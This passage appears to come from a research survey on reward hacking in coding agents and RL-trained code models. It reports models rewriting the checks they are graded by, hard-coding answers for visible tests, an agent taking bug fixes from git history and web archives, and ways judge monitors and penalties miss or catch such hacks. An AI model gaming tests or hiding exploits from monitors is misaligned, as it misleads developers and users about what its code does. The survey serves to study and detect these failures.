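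Nearly all the compiler's failures involved invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. It should have rejected these programs but compiled them. The torture suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so the project's main tests had never covered rejection. The overall score understates this weakness because 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from the torture suite. If the compiler passed all of those again, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

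### A few cheating examples before training

The agents in SpecBench and the kernel experiments worked with fixed model weights. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on a puzzle simple enough to grade exactly. The model gets a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, and has to combine all of them by arithmetic to reach a target, such as 57.

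The model receives the puzzle as two Python files, one for the solution and one that checks it, and returns both, so it can edit the check. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned solution passes the returned check. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target and uses each of the original numbers once. Training used only the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting. Khalifa and colleagues count an answer as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

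They first trained eight small open models directly. Two learned to hack, and the others got better at the puzzle. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B, usually changed the target. For example, when it couldn't reach 57, it replaced the target with 175, which it could reach as 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers before they start reinforcement learning. To imitate this, Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter missed these hacks because it used the same check.

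After fine-tuning on this data, the models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to hack when trained directly, reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96% of the puzzles when it gave its most likely answer, always by rewriting the check. Both models solved fewer puzzles without hacking than they had earlier in training. However, Llama 3.1-8B hardly ever hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

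The cheating examples seem to have caused this, rather than fine-tuning in general. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the data and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

GRPO's credit assignment helps explain why so few examples can matter. Training used groups of eight answers, so if a model cheats in 1% of its answers, about 8% of groups contain at least one cheat. On a puzzle the model can't solve, that cheat may be the only rewarded answer and then gets the largest possible advantage, so training reinforces cheating most strongly on the hardest puzzles.

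The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Models trained on a larger share of hacks began to hack sooner. Llama 3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with the 5% set, which contained 100 hacks. It had stayed below 20% after training on almost twice as many hacks in a set of 15,599 examples.

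### From puzzles to coding problems

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether the models had cheated on each solution, for example by copying answers from the visible tests. Failing the hidden tests didn't count as cheating, because an ordinary bug can also make a solution fail them.

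Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share judged to be cheating rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B it reached 17%. On harder problems from LeetCode, the rates were 10% to 14%. One task was to add up a list of numbers after squaring some and cubing others, depending on their positions. The model's function returned 6 for the list in the first visible test, 14 for the list in the second, and 0 for anything else.

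These models had practised rewriting or relaxing a check on puzzles, but on HumanEval they hard-coded answers into functions. The training had evidently taught them something broader than a specific technique. However, the HumanEval prompts used the same two-file format as the puzzles and told the model that only the tests would count, so the rates might be lower for requests that look less like the training tasks.

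### How often real tests reward wrong code

A developer can prevent this kind of tampering by making the test files read-only. Weak tests are harder to avoid. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often weak tests accept a wrong program, starting with SWE-bench Verified. Each task in that benchmark is a real bug report from an open-source project, and a model must write a patch that makes the project's tests pass.

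For 49 of these tasks, Rajan had a language model write patches designed to pass the tests without fixing the bug, then ran every patch that passed and compared its behaviour with the developers' fix. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 11 tasks (22.4%) had a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate was 57.8%, averaged over three runs. One of the patches that passed applies its change only when one of two particular test functions is running.

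Both rates need some discounting. The attacker saw the first 30 lines of the real fix, which a model in training wouldn't see, and without them Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch can also behave differently without being wrong. When the count includes only differences on inputs described in the bug report, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but three of the 14 tasks it counted as vulnerable accepted only the correct fix.

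An attack shows what the tests allow, but not what models submit in training, so Rajan also examined 5,016 recorded solutions that developers had used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Each solution had been included because it passed the tests. Rajan ran a sample of 873 alongside the real fixes, and 169 of them (19.4%) gave a different result on a case that the task describes. A language model reviewed these 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the sample. Most of the others differed only in harmless ways, such as the order of the output. The figure would rise to 10.5% if it included every solution that either of two model reviewers called wrong. No person checked the labels.

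One of the wrong fixes checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table. Another made a registry load only 400 of its 589 components. In two other training sets, the share of wrong fixes was 5.4% (R2E-Gym) and 2.3% (Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces).

All three shares are higher than the 1.2% that was enough to corrupt models in the Countdown experiment. But those models learned a trick that works on every puzzle, whereas many of the wrong fixes are incomplete repairs, including seven of the nine in Open-SWE-Traces. A model that imitates them may not learn any general way to cheat.

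Estimates also depend heavily on what counts as wrong. *TestJack* (2026) describes a tool that takes a passing solution, writes new tests for requirements it may have missed, and keeps the tests that the reference solution passes. Across six models and five benchmarks, 34.4% of the solutions previously marked correct violated the task's requirements, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. On DeepSWE, one of these benchmarks, the tool rejected 43.5% of passing solutions, while Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) as wrong.

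The two audits examined different solutions, but the gap between their results probably comes mostly from how serious a discrepancy each required before counting a solution as wrong. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it gave a different result on a stated requirement and three model reviews then judged it wrong. The first condition alone would have flagged 542 of the 1,344 patches, or 40%, close to the other tool's figure.

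### When weak tests did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, directly tested whether training on weak tests makes a model worse. Zhang trained two versions of the same small model on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Rewards came from the original tests for one version, about three per task, and from about 105 automatically generated tests per task for the other. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 steps.

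The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but did no measurable damage to performance on held-out tasks. On those tasks, scored with the stronger tests, the two versions differed by 0.20 points, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. Two other small models gave similar results.

One reason is that the share of wrong programs among those that passed didn't grow during training. In the formula from Moya and colleagues, the pass rate p can rise without reducing correctness as long as the wrong share q stays the same. Zhang also found that the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so those outputs didn't originate in training. When a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both get the same advantage, so the update doesn't directly favour the wrong one. This isn't true of rewards for speed, because a kernel specialised to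 the measured sizes can get a higher reward than a better general one.

The result covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short functions and fairly brief training. Training improved the main model by only two or three points on held-out tasks in either version, so there was little gain for bad rewards to reduce. The stronger tests were also imperfect. When Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them in the main experiment, only 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faulty tests, different conventions or time limits.

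In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a trained model engaged in hacking, but that the hacking added almost nothing to its benchmark score. They trained models on artificial programming-contest problems, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems with hidden tests, reinforcement learning raised their 14-billion-parameter model's score from 64.2% to 67.5% on one set of problems and from 59.1% to 63.4% on a later set.

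Wu and colleagues then read 700 solutions from a model trained this way, four for each of 175 problems. Sixty of them (8.6%) contained a hacking pattern. Fifty-six stored the sample inputs and outputs from the problem statement, and the other four printed a constant or a similar guess. Of the 60, 59 failed every hidden test. The other one passed because it contained a correct algorithm as well as the stored answers.

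Only one of the 566 passing solutions therefore contained a hack, and that solution would have passed without it. The sample may not be typical, since its 81% pass rate is well above the model's reported scores. But hacks would have to be far more common among passing solutions to explain a gain of three or four points.

The training reward may explain why the model wrote these programs. A program earned 5 times the fraction of tests it passed, so when the model couldn't solve a problem, passing one test in ten still earned 0.5 instead of 0. The count covers only the model after training, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning made such programs more common.

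Results on other benchmarks also suggest that the 14-billion-parameter model really improved. Reinforcement learning raised its score on LiveBench from 75.5% to 82.7% and on problems from the contest site Codeforces from 45.6% to 48.3%, although its score on an extended version of MBPP fell from 73.4% to 73.0%.

### A jump on one benchmark

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside, a company that trains coding models, discovered a problem in a reinforcement learning run for its model Laguna M.1. Over a weekend, the model's score rose 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified. The new score of about 64% would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped, so the team suspected a hack.

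They soon found that the agent had read the solution in the project's version history. Each task contains a copy of a real software project, restored to its state just before developers fixed the bug, but the copies still included the later changes recorded in the version-control system git. The agent searched those changes for ones related to the bug and found the fix.

The team removed the later history from the task files, but when they read more of the agent's work, they found it looking for solutions elsewhere. It tried to copy projects from GitHub, download other releases of the same software, and search web archives. Not all of these attempts succeeded. Other companies' agents did similar things. On a task in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark involving the text adventure *Zork I*, an agent running GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning site for the list of moves.

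Some searches were hard to classify. For a graphics task, the agent found a small program online that solved a similar problem and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues don't consider this clear cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is part of software engineering.

More held-out tests for the same tasks wouldn't have exposed the copied fixes, because a patch taken from the project's own history is correct and should pass any fair test of that bug. But such a patch is no evidence that the model could fix a bug nobody has fixed yet, which is what a user would need. The other benchmarks measured that ability better, at least where the agent hadn't found the answers.

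## What a held-out gap shows and what it misses

Unlike those copied fixes, an honest attempt can pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones. Researchers disagree about whether to call that reward hacking.

### Whether a gap proves hacking

Zhao and colleagues treat any gap on SpecBench as reward hacking, because the held-out tests add no requirement to the specification. Khalifa and colleagues hold that such a gap alone isn't evidence of hacking, since ordinary mistakes also produce one.

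Two programs from their experiments illustrate this. One task asks for the largest number below n that divides n evenly. The visible tests used 3 and 7, both prime, so the right answer was 1 each time. A trained model wrote a function that always returns 1, with a comment saying this makes the test pass. The other task is to reorder and lower the numbers in a list until it starts at 1 and never rises by more than 1 at a time, and then return the largest number left. The model sorted the list and capped each number correctly, but did not set the first one to 1. All three visible lists already contained a 1, so the program passed. For a list of two fives, it returns 5 instead of 2. Both programs pass the visible tests and fail on other inputs, but only the first shows any sign that it was written just to pass the tests.

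The SpecBench argument also fails to account for difficulty. A complete program has no gap, but an incomplete one usually does, even if nobody gamed the tests. Suppose each feature of a program works in 95% of its uses, independently of the others. A test of one feature then passes 95% of the time, and a test that combines four passes 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The gap is about 14 points even if the programmer never saw a test. Zhao and colleagues also apply the label to the 14.5-point gap of Claude's C Compiler. Nobody had tuned that program on SpecBench's visible tests, so the gap shows a real weakness in the compiler rather than an effect of optimising for those tests.

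Part of the dispute is over terminology, since Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits. A gap on fair tests is good evidence that the visible score overstates how well the program works, but only weak evidence about the cause.

### Exploit, overfitting or inability

A held-out gap can come from a deliberate exploit, in which the model writes code to recognise the tests or tampers with them. It can also come from overfitting, in which the model tries to write general code but the feedback steers it towards whatever the visible tests check. Or the model may be unable to write the program, regardless of the tests. The user gets a broken program in each case, but a developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

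The evidence for an exploit is usually in the code. The judge model that Khalifa and colleagues used to look for hard-coded answers agreed with human annotators on 75% to 97% of solutions, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning of the model that produced the code can also help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. The other 28% did not, so a program can contain an exploit even when the model gives no rationale for it.

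A researcher can separate overfitting from inability by supplying the missing feedback and checking whether the gap closes. Zhao and colleagues did this by expanding the visible suites with tests that combine features, while keeping the held-out suites the same. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could connect the features once the tests required it. On several other tasks the gap barely changed, which suggests that the agent couldn't do the work. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and Zhao and colleagues think this happened because the larger suite had conflicting requirements for tightly connected code.

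Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, sorted individual programs by cause. They gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 154 hard programming-contest problems, in a folder where the agents could read and edit the test files. They held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test:

- Seven were hacks.
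- Three were heuristics, shortcuts that work on many inputs without solving the problem in general.
- Three used an algorithm that was too slow.
- One missed an edge case.

The four ordinary failures each failed only one held-out test, so the number of failed tests gives some hint of the cause. Five of the seven hacks were on problems with faulty tests. On the remaining problems, only two of the nine programs with a gap were hacks. The sample is small, but the result supports Khalifa and colleagues' caution.

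A gap in speed can also arise just because the held-out size left little room for improvement, as in two of Gallego's 16 failed transfers.

### Kernels made for one shape

Engineers often tune kernels for particular shapes. A company that runs one neural network at fixed sizes only needs the fastest kernel for those sizes. Yet the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues lists specialising to a narrow set of shapes as an exploit.

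For that company, the task called for specialisation. A failure on other shapes should count against a kernel only if the task required a general one. Gallego's sumcheck task required the models to read the degree at runtime, so the slow path for degree 3 is a fair complaint. A KernelBench task with one fixed size has no such requirement, so a kernel that is slow at other sizes has still done the job.

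Wrong answers are harder to excuse than slow ones. If a kernel tuned for 4,096 columns also accepts 4,000 and returns wrong numbers, a user may never notice. A careful engineer would make it reject other sizes or pass them to the original code. With that fallback, the speedup at other sizes is 1.0, which does no harm. Gallego's rule would still count this as a failed transfer, because it requires a speedup of at least 1.05 on the held-out configuration. The 30% failure rate therefore includes both harmful and harmless specialisation.

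How much a slow path matters depends on how often it runs. A kernel might have a speedup of 2 on the visible sizes and 0.5 on a held-out size. If the held-out size took 2% of a user's original running time, the new time is 0.98/2 + 0.02/0.5 = 0.53 of the original, an overall speedup of about 1.9. If it took half, the new time is 1.25 times the original, and the user would have been better off with the old kernel. The held-out speedup is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't determine which kernel is faster for a given user.

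A shifted test is fair, then, if the task description or the program's interface covers the new input, somebody has shown that a program can pass, and the test accepts every answer that the description allows. Nine of the EvilGenie problems broke the last condition. Some accepted only one of several valid outputs, and others had test cases that contradicted the problem statement. The three agents hard-coded answers on 22% to 44% of these problems, compared with 0% to 2.1% of the others. Some of the nine could hardly be passed without hard-coding, so a program that failed their held-out tests may well have been a genuine attempt to solve the problem as described.

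### Bad programs with no gap

The gap misses any fault that leaves the visible and held-out scores equal, as with the constant softmax kernel.

Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests with two other ways of finding hacks. One checked for edits to the test files. In the other, a judge model read the problem and the final program and labelled the program a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. People then reviewed the programs that any of the three methods had flagged.

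On the 145 problems with sound tests, three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed every held-out test. Gemini CLI once removed the time limit from the testing script, but its program was correct and also passed the original tests. Some hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests, so their visible and held-out scores were both low. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same problem with looking only at high scores. METR first inspected unusually high-scoring runs, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found hacks. It found far more attempts the second time because many hacks had failed.

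When GPT-5 judged solutions to the problems with sound tests, Gabor and colleagues found one false alarm and no missed hacks, and they concluded that held-out tests added little. But the study had only 12 confirmed cases in 308 runs, and people read only a sample of the programs that no method had flagged. The held-out tests were also chosen at random from the same suite as the visible ones, so a shortcut that worked across the range of the visible tests usually passed them too. Tests drawn from a different distribution can find problems that a reader of the code would miss, such as the slowdown in Opus 4.7's carry-less multiplication kernel.

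Hacks that pass the tests seem to be much more common in work on real software. Shetty and Jain (2025) help run GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up existing codebases. A patch succeeds if the code stays correct and reaches at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Their HackDetector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a list of criteria, asks several times whether the model's patch is a hack, and takes the majority answer.

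The detector labelled 30% of the solutions as hacks on average. The correctness tests caught some of these, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed, and for OpenAI's o3 it was as high as 30%. Some patches stored the results of earlier calls, some fitted the test data, and some deleted features to save time. More correctness tests would catch only some of these hacks. A test that uses a deleted feature will fail, but a stored result is still correct, so exposing it takes a timing run with new inputs. Raising the required speedup also removed many of the hacks, since crude tricks rarely matched the expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand, which reduces false alarms but can't show how many hacks the detector missed.

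### How often judge models miss hacks

Judges do worse when the hacks are subtle. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 coding sessions, 268 of which contain a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, with instructions to make the hacks realistic and hard to spot, and three software engineers reviewed them. GPT-5.2, the best of the six judges tested, had a detection rate of 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it could compare sessions in a group.

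These percentages aren't the share of hacks caught. The detection rate is a macro F1 score. For each class, hacked and clean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the judge's labels for that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class that it finds. The macro score is the average of the two. With TRACE's mix of sessions, a judge that never flagged anything would score about 33%. A judge could score 63% by catching 63% of the hacks and wrongly flagging 37% of the clean sessions, or by catching only 35% of the hacks with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5, as a judge, was an extreme case of the second type. Everything it flagged was a hack, but it missed most of them.

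The judges identified the type of hack better when it involved the tests than when it depended on context, as with misused tools. They also tended to find no hack in a session if the user had accepted the result. Deshpande and colleagues wanted difficult cases, so judges probably miss fewer hacks in short contest programs like EvilGenie's.

False alarms become a problem when hacks are rare. Gabor and colleagues report that METR's judge missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs, and that METR found hacks in 2.3% of GPT-5's runs. At those rates, a judge applied to 1,000 runs would flag about 19 of the 23 hacks and about 45 honest runs. Most of the flagged runs would be honest, so someone would still have to read the flagged programs.

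### Counting attempts to cheat

Other benchmarks count how often an agent tries to cheat, regardless of its score, so they measure something different from the gap. The SpecBench database with a 65-point gap involved no cheating, and an agent that reads an answer key and still fails has cheated without creating a gap.

The held-out gap and the rate of cheating can move in opposite directions as models improve. On SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. But *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than three newer models on four matched tasks. The older models noticed fewer opportunities to cheat and took fewer of those they noticed.

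Each task in CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, implies that the agent should do its own work but contains a planted clue that leads to an answer. For instance, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata names a file with the coordinates. Noticing the clue is allowed, but trying to open the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails. The overall score is the plain average of ten category scores. One category, sycophancy, is scored by how far an agent's estimates shift towards the user's views, rather than by counting attempts.

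On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a benchmark for reward hacking. The benchmark measures how often agents exploit weaknesses in a task's objectives or scoring without completing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even at the two lower rates, an agent that met 50 such opportunities a day would cheat about twice every five days at 0.8% and about twice a day at 4.1%.

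Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also sells its services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. These ties are a reason to want a second measurement, and three of the models appear in both benchmarks.

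| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench, overall | CheatBench, software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% | 5% |

Both benchmarks put Opus 5.5 far below the other two, which gives some support to Gray Swan's results. They differ on the levels and on which of the other two is worse. Further benchmarks, which tested other models, give different ranges. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% to 13.9%.

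A model's cheating rate depends on how tempting the scenarios are and how clearly they forbid the shortcut, so these benchmarks don't all estimate a single underlying rate. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of a chess task to ask agents to show their chess ability against other players, rather than to beat the best chess algorithms, cheating fell sharply. The software around the model also affects the rate. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its developer's own agent software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative.

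The definition of cheating can change the measured rate just as much. In EvilGenie, the GPT-5 judge labelled 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as hacks, but counting heuristics as hacks too raises the share to 25.3%.

An overall score also depends on the choice of categories. Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of CheatBench's mathematics tasks, where the agent has to prove an open conjecture and can find a planted proof. Without that category, its average would be about 5.6% instead of 11%, close to Gray Swan's 4.1%. GPT-6 Sol scored 72% overall but 0% in software engineering. That 0% is little evidence of the size of its held-out gap, because the category mainly checks whether an agent looks for the existing fix. A patch the agent wrote itself to fit the visible tests wouldn't count as cheating.

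## Which changes to tests and rewards narrow the gap

A developer who finds a gap between visible and held-out test scores can change the visible tests, the held-out check, the reward or the agent. The gap can shrink without any benefit to users. Suppose a program passes 100% of the visible tests and 40% of the held-out ones. Raising the held-out score to 80% cuts the gap from 60 points to 20, but so does lowering the visible score to 60%. A change's effect on the held-out score therefore matters more than its effect on the gap.

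### More varied visible tests

For version 0.1 of KernelBench, the Scaling Intelligence Lab added a function that draws test inputs from a mixture of normal, uniform, Laplace, exponential and lognormal distributions. Some of these produce large values much more often than the default normal distribution. For example, the softmax kernel that exponentiates each input directly fails when an input exceeds about 88.7. Laplace and exponential inputs practically never get that large, but about one in 275,000 lognormal inputs does. A tensor of 10 million lognormal numbers would contain roughly 36 such values, enough to expose the fault.

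Mixed inputs don't change a tensor's shape, so the matrix kernel without an edge check would still pass. The lab reports no measured effect on hacking. It also warns that when it patches one exploit, others appear that are often harder to detect. It recommends reading any program with a high score.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of richer visible tests on SpecBench by comparing three visible suites: the original, one with added tests that combine features, and one with added tests about as hard as the held-out ones. Richer tests cut the SQL database's gap from 35 points to 9 but widened the C compiler's by 25 points.

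The SQL result is encouraging but small. There were only 11 held-out tests, so if the visible score stayed at 100%, the agent passed about three more of them. If the agent instead failed some of the harder visible tests, the real gain was smaller. Adding tests had the opposite effect on the C compiler, so a developer has to try it on each task to find out whether it helps.

Richer visible tests also make the held-out suite a weaker check. As the two suites become more alike, a small gap in scores is weaker evidence that the code will work on inputs that resemble neither.

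### Held-out checks that a model can't anticipate

Gallego draws six rules for designing held-out checks from the kernel searches.

| Rule | Evidence from the searches |
|---|---|
| Check that the task description doesn't reveal the held-out setting | Three of twelve did, and code written for that setting disappeared when Gallego removed it |
| Vary something a model can't list or look up | Grids 192 and 1,536 cells wide exposed kernels with fast paths for powers of two |
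| Don't rely on rules in the prompt | The sumcheck kernel obeyed a ban on fixed constants, then branched on the degree it had read |
| Treat code scans as a first filter | A text search finds explicit branches but misses the carry-less multiplication slowdown |
| Measure held-out speed as well as correctness | Only 2 of the 16 failures gave wrong answers |
| Report the cause of each failure | Two failures had no room to improve, and four passes relied on a leaked setting |

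The fifth rule has the clearest support. A check for correctness alone would have passed 14 of the 16 kernels whose gains failed to transfer. Eight of the nine kernels with a neglected path were correct on the held-out configuration but slower than the kernel the search started from. A developer who measured their speed could avoid the slowdown by going back to the starting kernel.

The second rule determines whether the check keeps working, since a model can't write a branch for every possible grid size or data distribution. Gallego also recommends running the same code in a heavier context and testing arithmetic that the search never executed. A developer could also draw the held-out size at random after the search ends, so that even the developer doesn't know it in advance.

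The first rule is the only one Gallego tested by running searches with and without it, and following it barely changed how many kernels passed. The other five are based on what the searches happened to produce. All six mainly improve the measurement, so they narrow the gap only if the developer then rejects the kernels that fail.

The third rule is probably too strong as a general claim, because one sentence in CheatBench's chess task greatly changed how often agents cheated. The sumcheck example shows that a model can obey a narrowly worded rule and still defeat its purpose, but a rule that states the purpose might work better.

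### A penalty for cheating

Researchers who train models to write GPU kernels mostly adjust the reward with fixed rules. Baronio and colleagues, for example, gave zero reward to programs that called PyTorch's functions. Capping the reward for speed and stopping training early also limit the damage, though stopping early gives up some real improvement. A more general approach is to have a monitor score each program for signs of cheating and subtract that score from the reward.

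Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained the model Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems with the reward

R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Their monitor, HackTrace, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it writes the code. They trained it on labelled examples of shortcuts, such as hard-coded outputs, special cases for the visible inputs and edited tests.

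The training examples included failed hacks. When the researchers instead trained monitors only on successful hacks, the monitors often gave failed hacks lower suspicion scores than honest programs. A penalty based on such a monitor could fail to deter a model from attempting hacks.

The next table shows results on held-out problems over the first 120 training steps. For some training problems, the visible tests included a wrong expected answer, so no correct program could pass them all. A separate model, GPT-5.4, classified each passing program as cheating or not.

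| Penalty weight λ | Share of passing programs that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

A weak penalty fails because cheating still pays better than an honest failure. At a weight of 0.5, the monitor gave successful cheats an average score of 0.88 and failing programs 0.16. A cheat therefore earned 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, while a failing program earned −0.08. When no honest program in the group passes, GRPO then pushes towards the cheat. Cheating stops paying when

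λ × (average ψ of cheats − average ψ of honest failures) > the reward for passing.

With these scores, λ has to exceed about 1.4, but this is only a guide because the scores change during training. In runs that continued to 360 steps at a weight of 1, cheating eventually fell to zero.

The strong penalties, with weights of 2 or 10, also improved the programs. With them, 16% to 17% of attempts were honest and passed the hidden tests, compared with 3% to 6% without a penalty. But another 9% to 12% of attempts passed the visible tests honestly and failed hidden ones. The penalty removed most of the exploits but not the part of the gap that comes from ordinary mistakes.

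The training prompt encouraged cheating by telling the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary" and saying that recognising the example inputs would count as success. When Jiang and colleagues removed that permission, the untrained model took shortcuts in 0.9% of sessions instead of 22%. The 81.6% is therefore not a typical rate for reinforcement learning, although it makes the penalty's effect more impressive. The wording mattered less when the model could edit the tests. Shortcuts appeared in 16.3% of those sessions with "by any means necessary" and 19.5% without it.

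### What the penalty costs in score

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows the drawback more directly. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on short Python problems, showing it one test per problem and hiding the rest. The reward was 1 for passing the visible test, minus a tiny amount for code length, so a short hard-coded answer scored slightly higher than a longer real solution. They trained the model this way ten times without an additional penalty and ten times with one.

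The penalty was again 10ψ, but ψ came from a different monitor, called a self-report probe. After the model has written its program, the harness adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes". The model processes this text, and a classifier uses the model's internal activations at the last token to estimate the probability that the program is a hack. The penalty doesn't depend on the hidden tests.

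| Result after 120 steps | No penalty | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in hacking | 7 | 2 |
| Runs that ended honest | 1 | 7 |
| Runs that collapsed | 2 | 1 |
| Average share of problems with the visible test passed | 68.5% | 50.2% |
| Average share of problems with all tests passed | 1.2% | 28.5% |

The averages are calculated from individual run results and include the collapsed runs, which passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems. A run counted as hacking if its gap exceeded 30 points and as honest otherwise.

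The seven hacking runs without a penalty passed the visible test on at least 90% of problems but passed all the tests on only one problem in 60. The seven honest runs with the penalty passed the visible test on 42% to 55% of problems and all the tests on 23% to 45%. The penalty lowered the visible score by about 18 points on average and raised real success by about 27 points, so a developer who compared only visible scores would have rejected it.

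The labels are rough. The only run labeled "honest" without a penalty didn't solve anything completely, and one of the two runs labeled "hacking" with the penalty had a gap of 33 points, just over the limit. Even so, chance would produce a difference this large in the number of honest runs only about 2% of the time.

A strong penalty can also make a model stop writing programs. In longer runs of the main experiment, one self-report probe gave honest programs an average score of about 0.2. At a penalty weight of 10, an honest pass therefore earned a reward of 1 but drew a penalty of about 2. By step 360, the model left the solution file empty in 90% of held-out attempts and passed honestly in only 2%. It no longer cheated and the gap was almost zero, but it rarely wrote a program. With HackTrace, the average penalty on an honest pass was only 0.05, and models still passed honestly in 22% of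 attempts. A self-report probe trained on more complete labels also avoided the collapse, so the failure came from the first probe's errors, not from self-report probes in general.

### Penalising or discarding flagged programs

Screening leaves a flagged program out of the training update instead of penalising it. A separate experiment compared screening with penalties by training Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a deliberate loophole. The harness called a function named run_tests, which the model could replace by defining its own function with that name. Before training, the model attempted this in 0.09% of answers. After 200 steps without intervention, it hacked 79% of the test problems.

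With a monitor that was always right, penalties reduced hacking to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Models trained with either method also programmed better than models trained with no loophole. So removing this hack need not reduce skill, although developers rarely have a perfect monitor.

With imperfect monitors, penalties prevented hacking more reliably than screening did, but screening reduced programming skill slightly less. A monitor that read internal activations was only 80% accurate during training, but penalties based on it prevented hacking in every run. A language-model judge was right only about half the time, though it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalties based on this judge also prevented hacking, but they clearly reduced programming skill. When the researchers used the same judge for screening, two of three runs ended in hacking. The judge flagged so many honest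 programs that few were left in each update, so the hacks it missed had a large influence.

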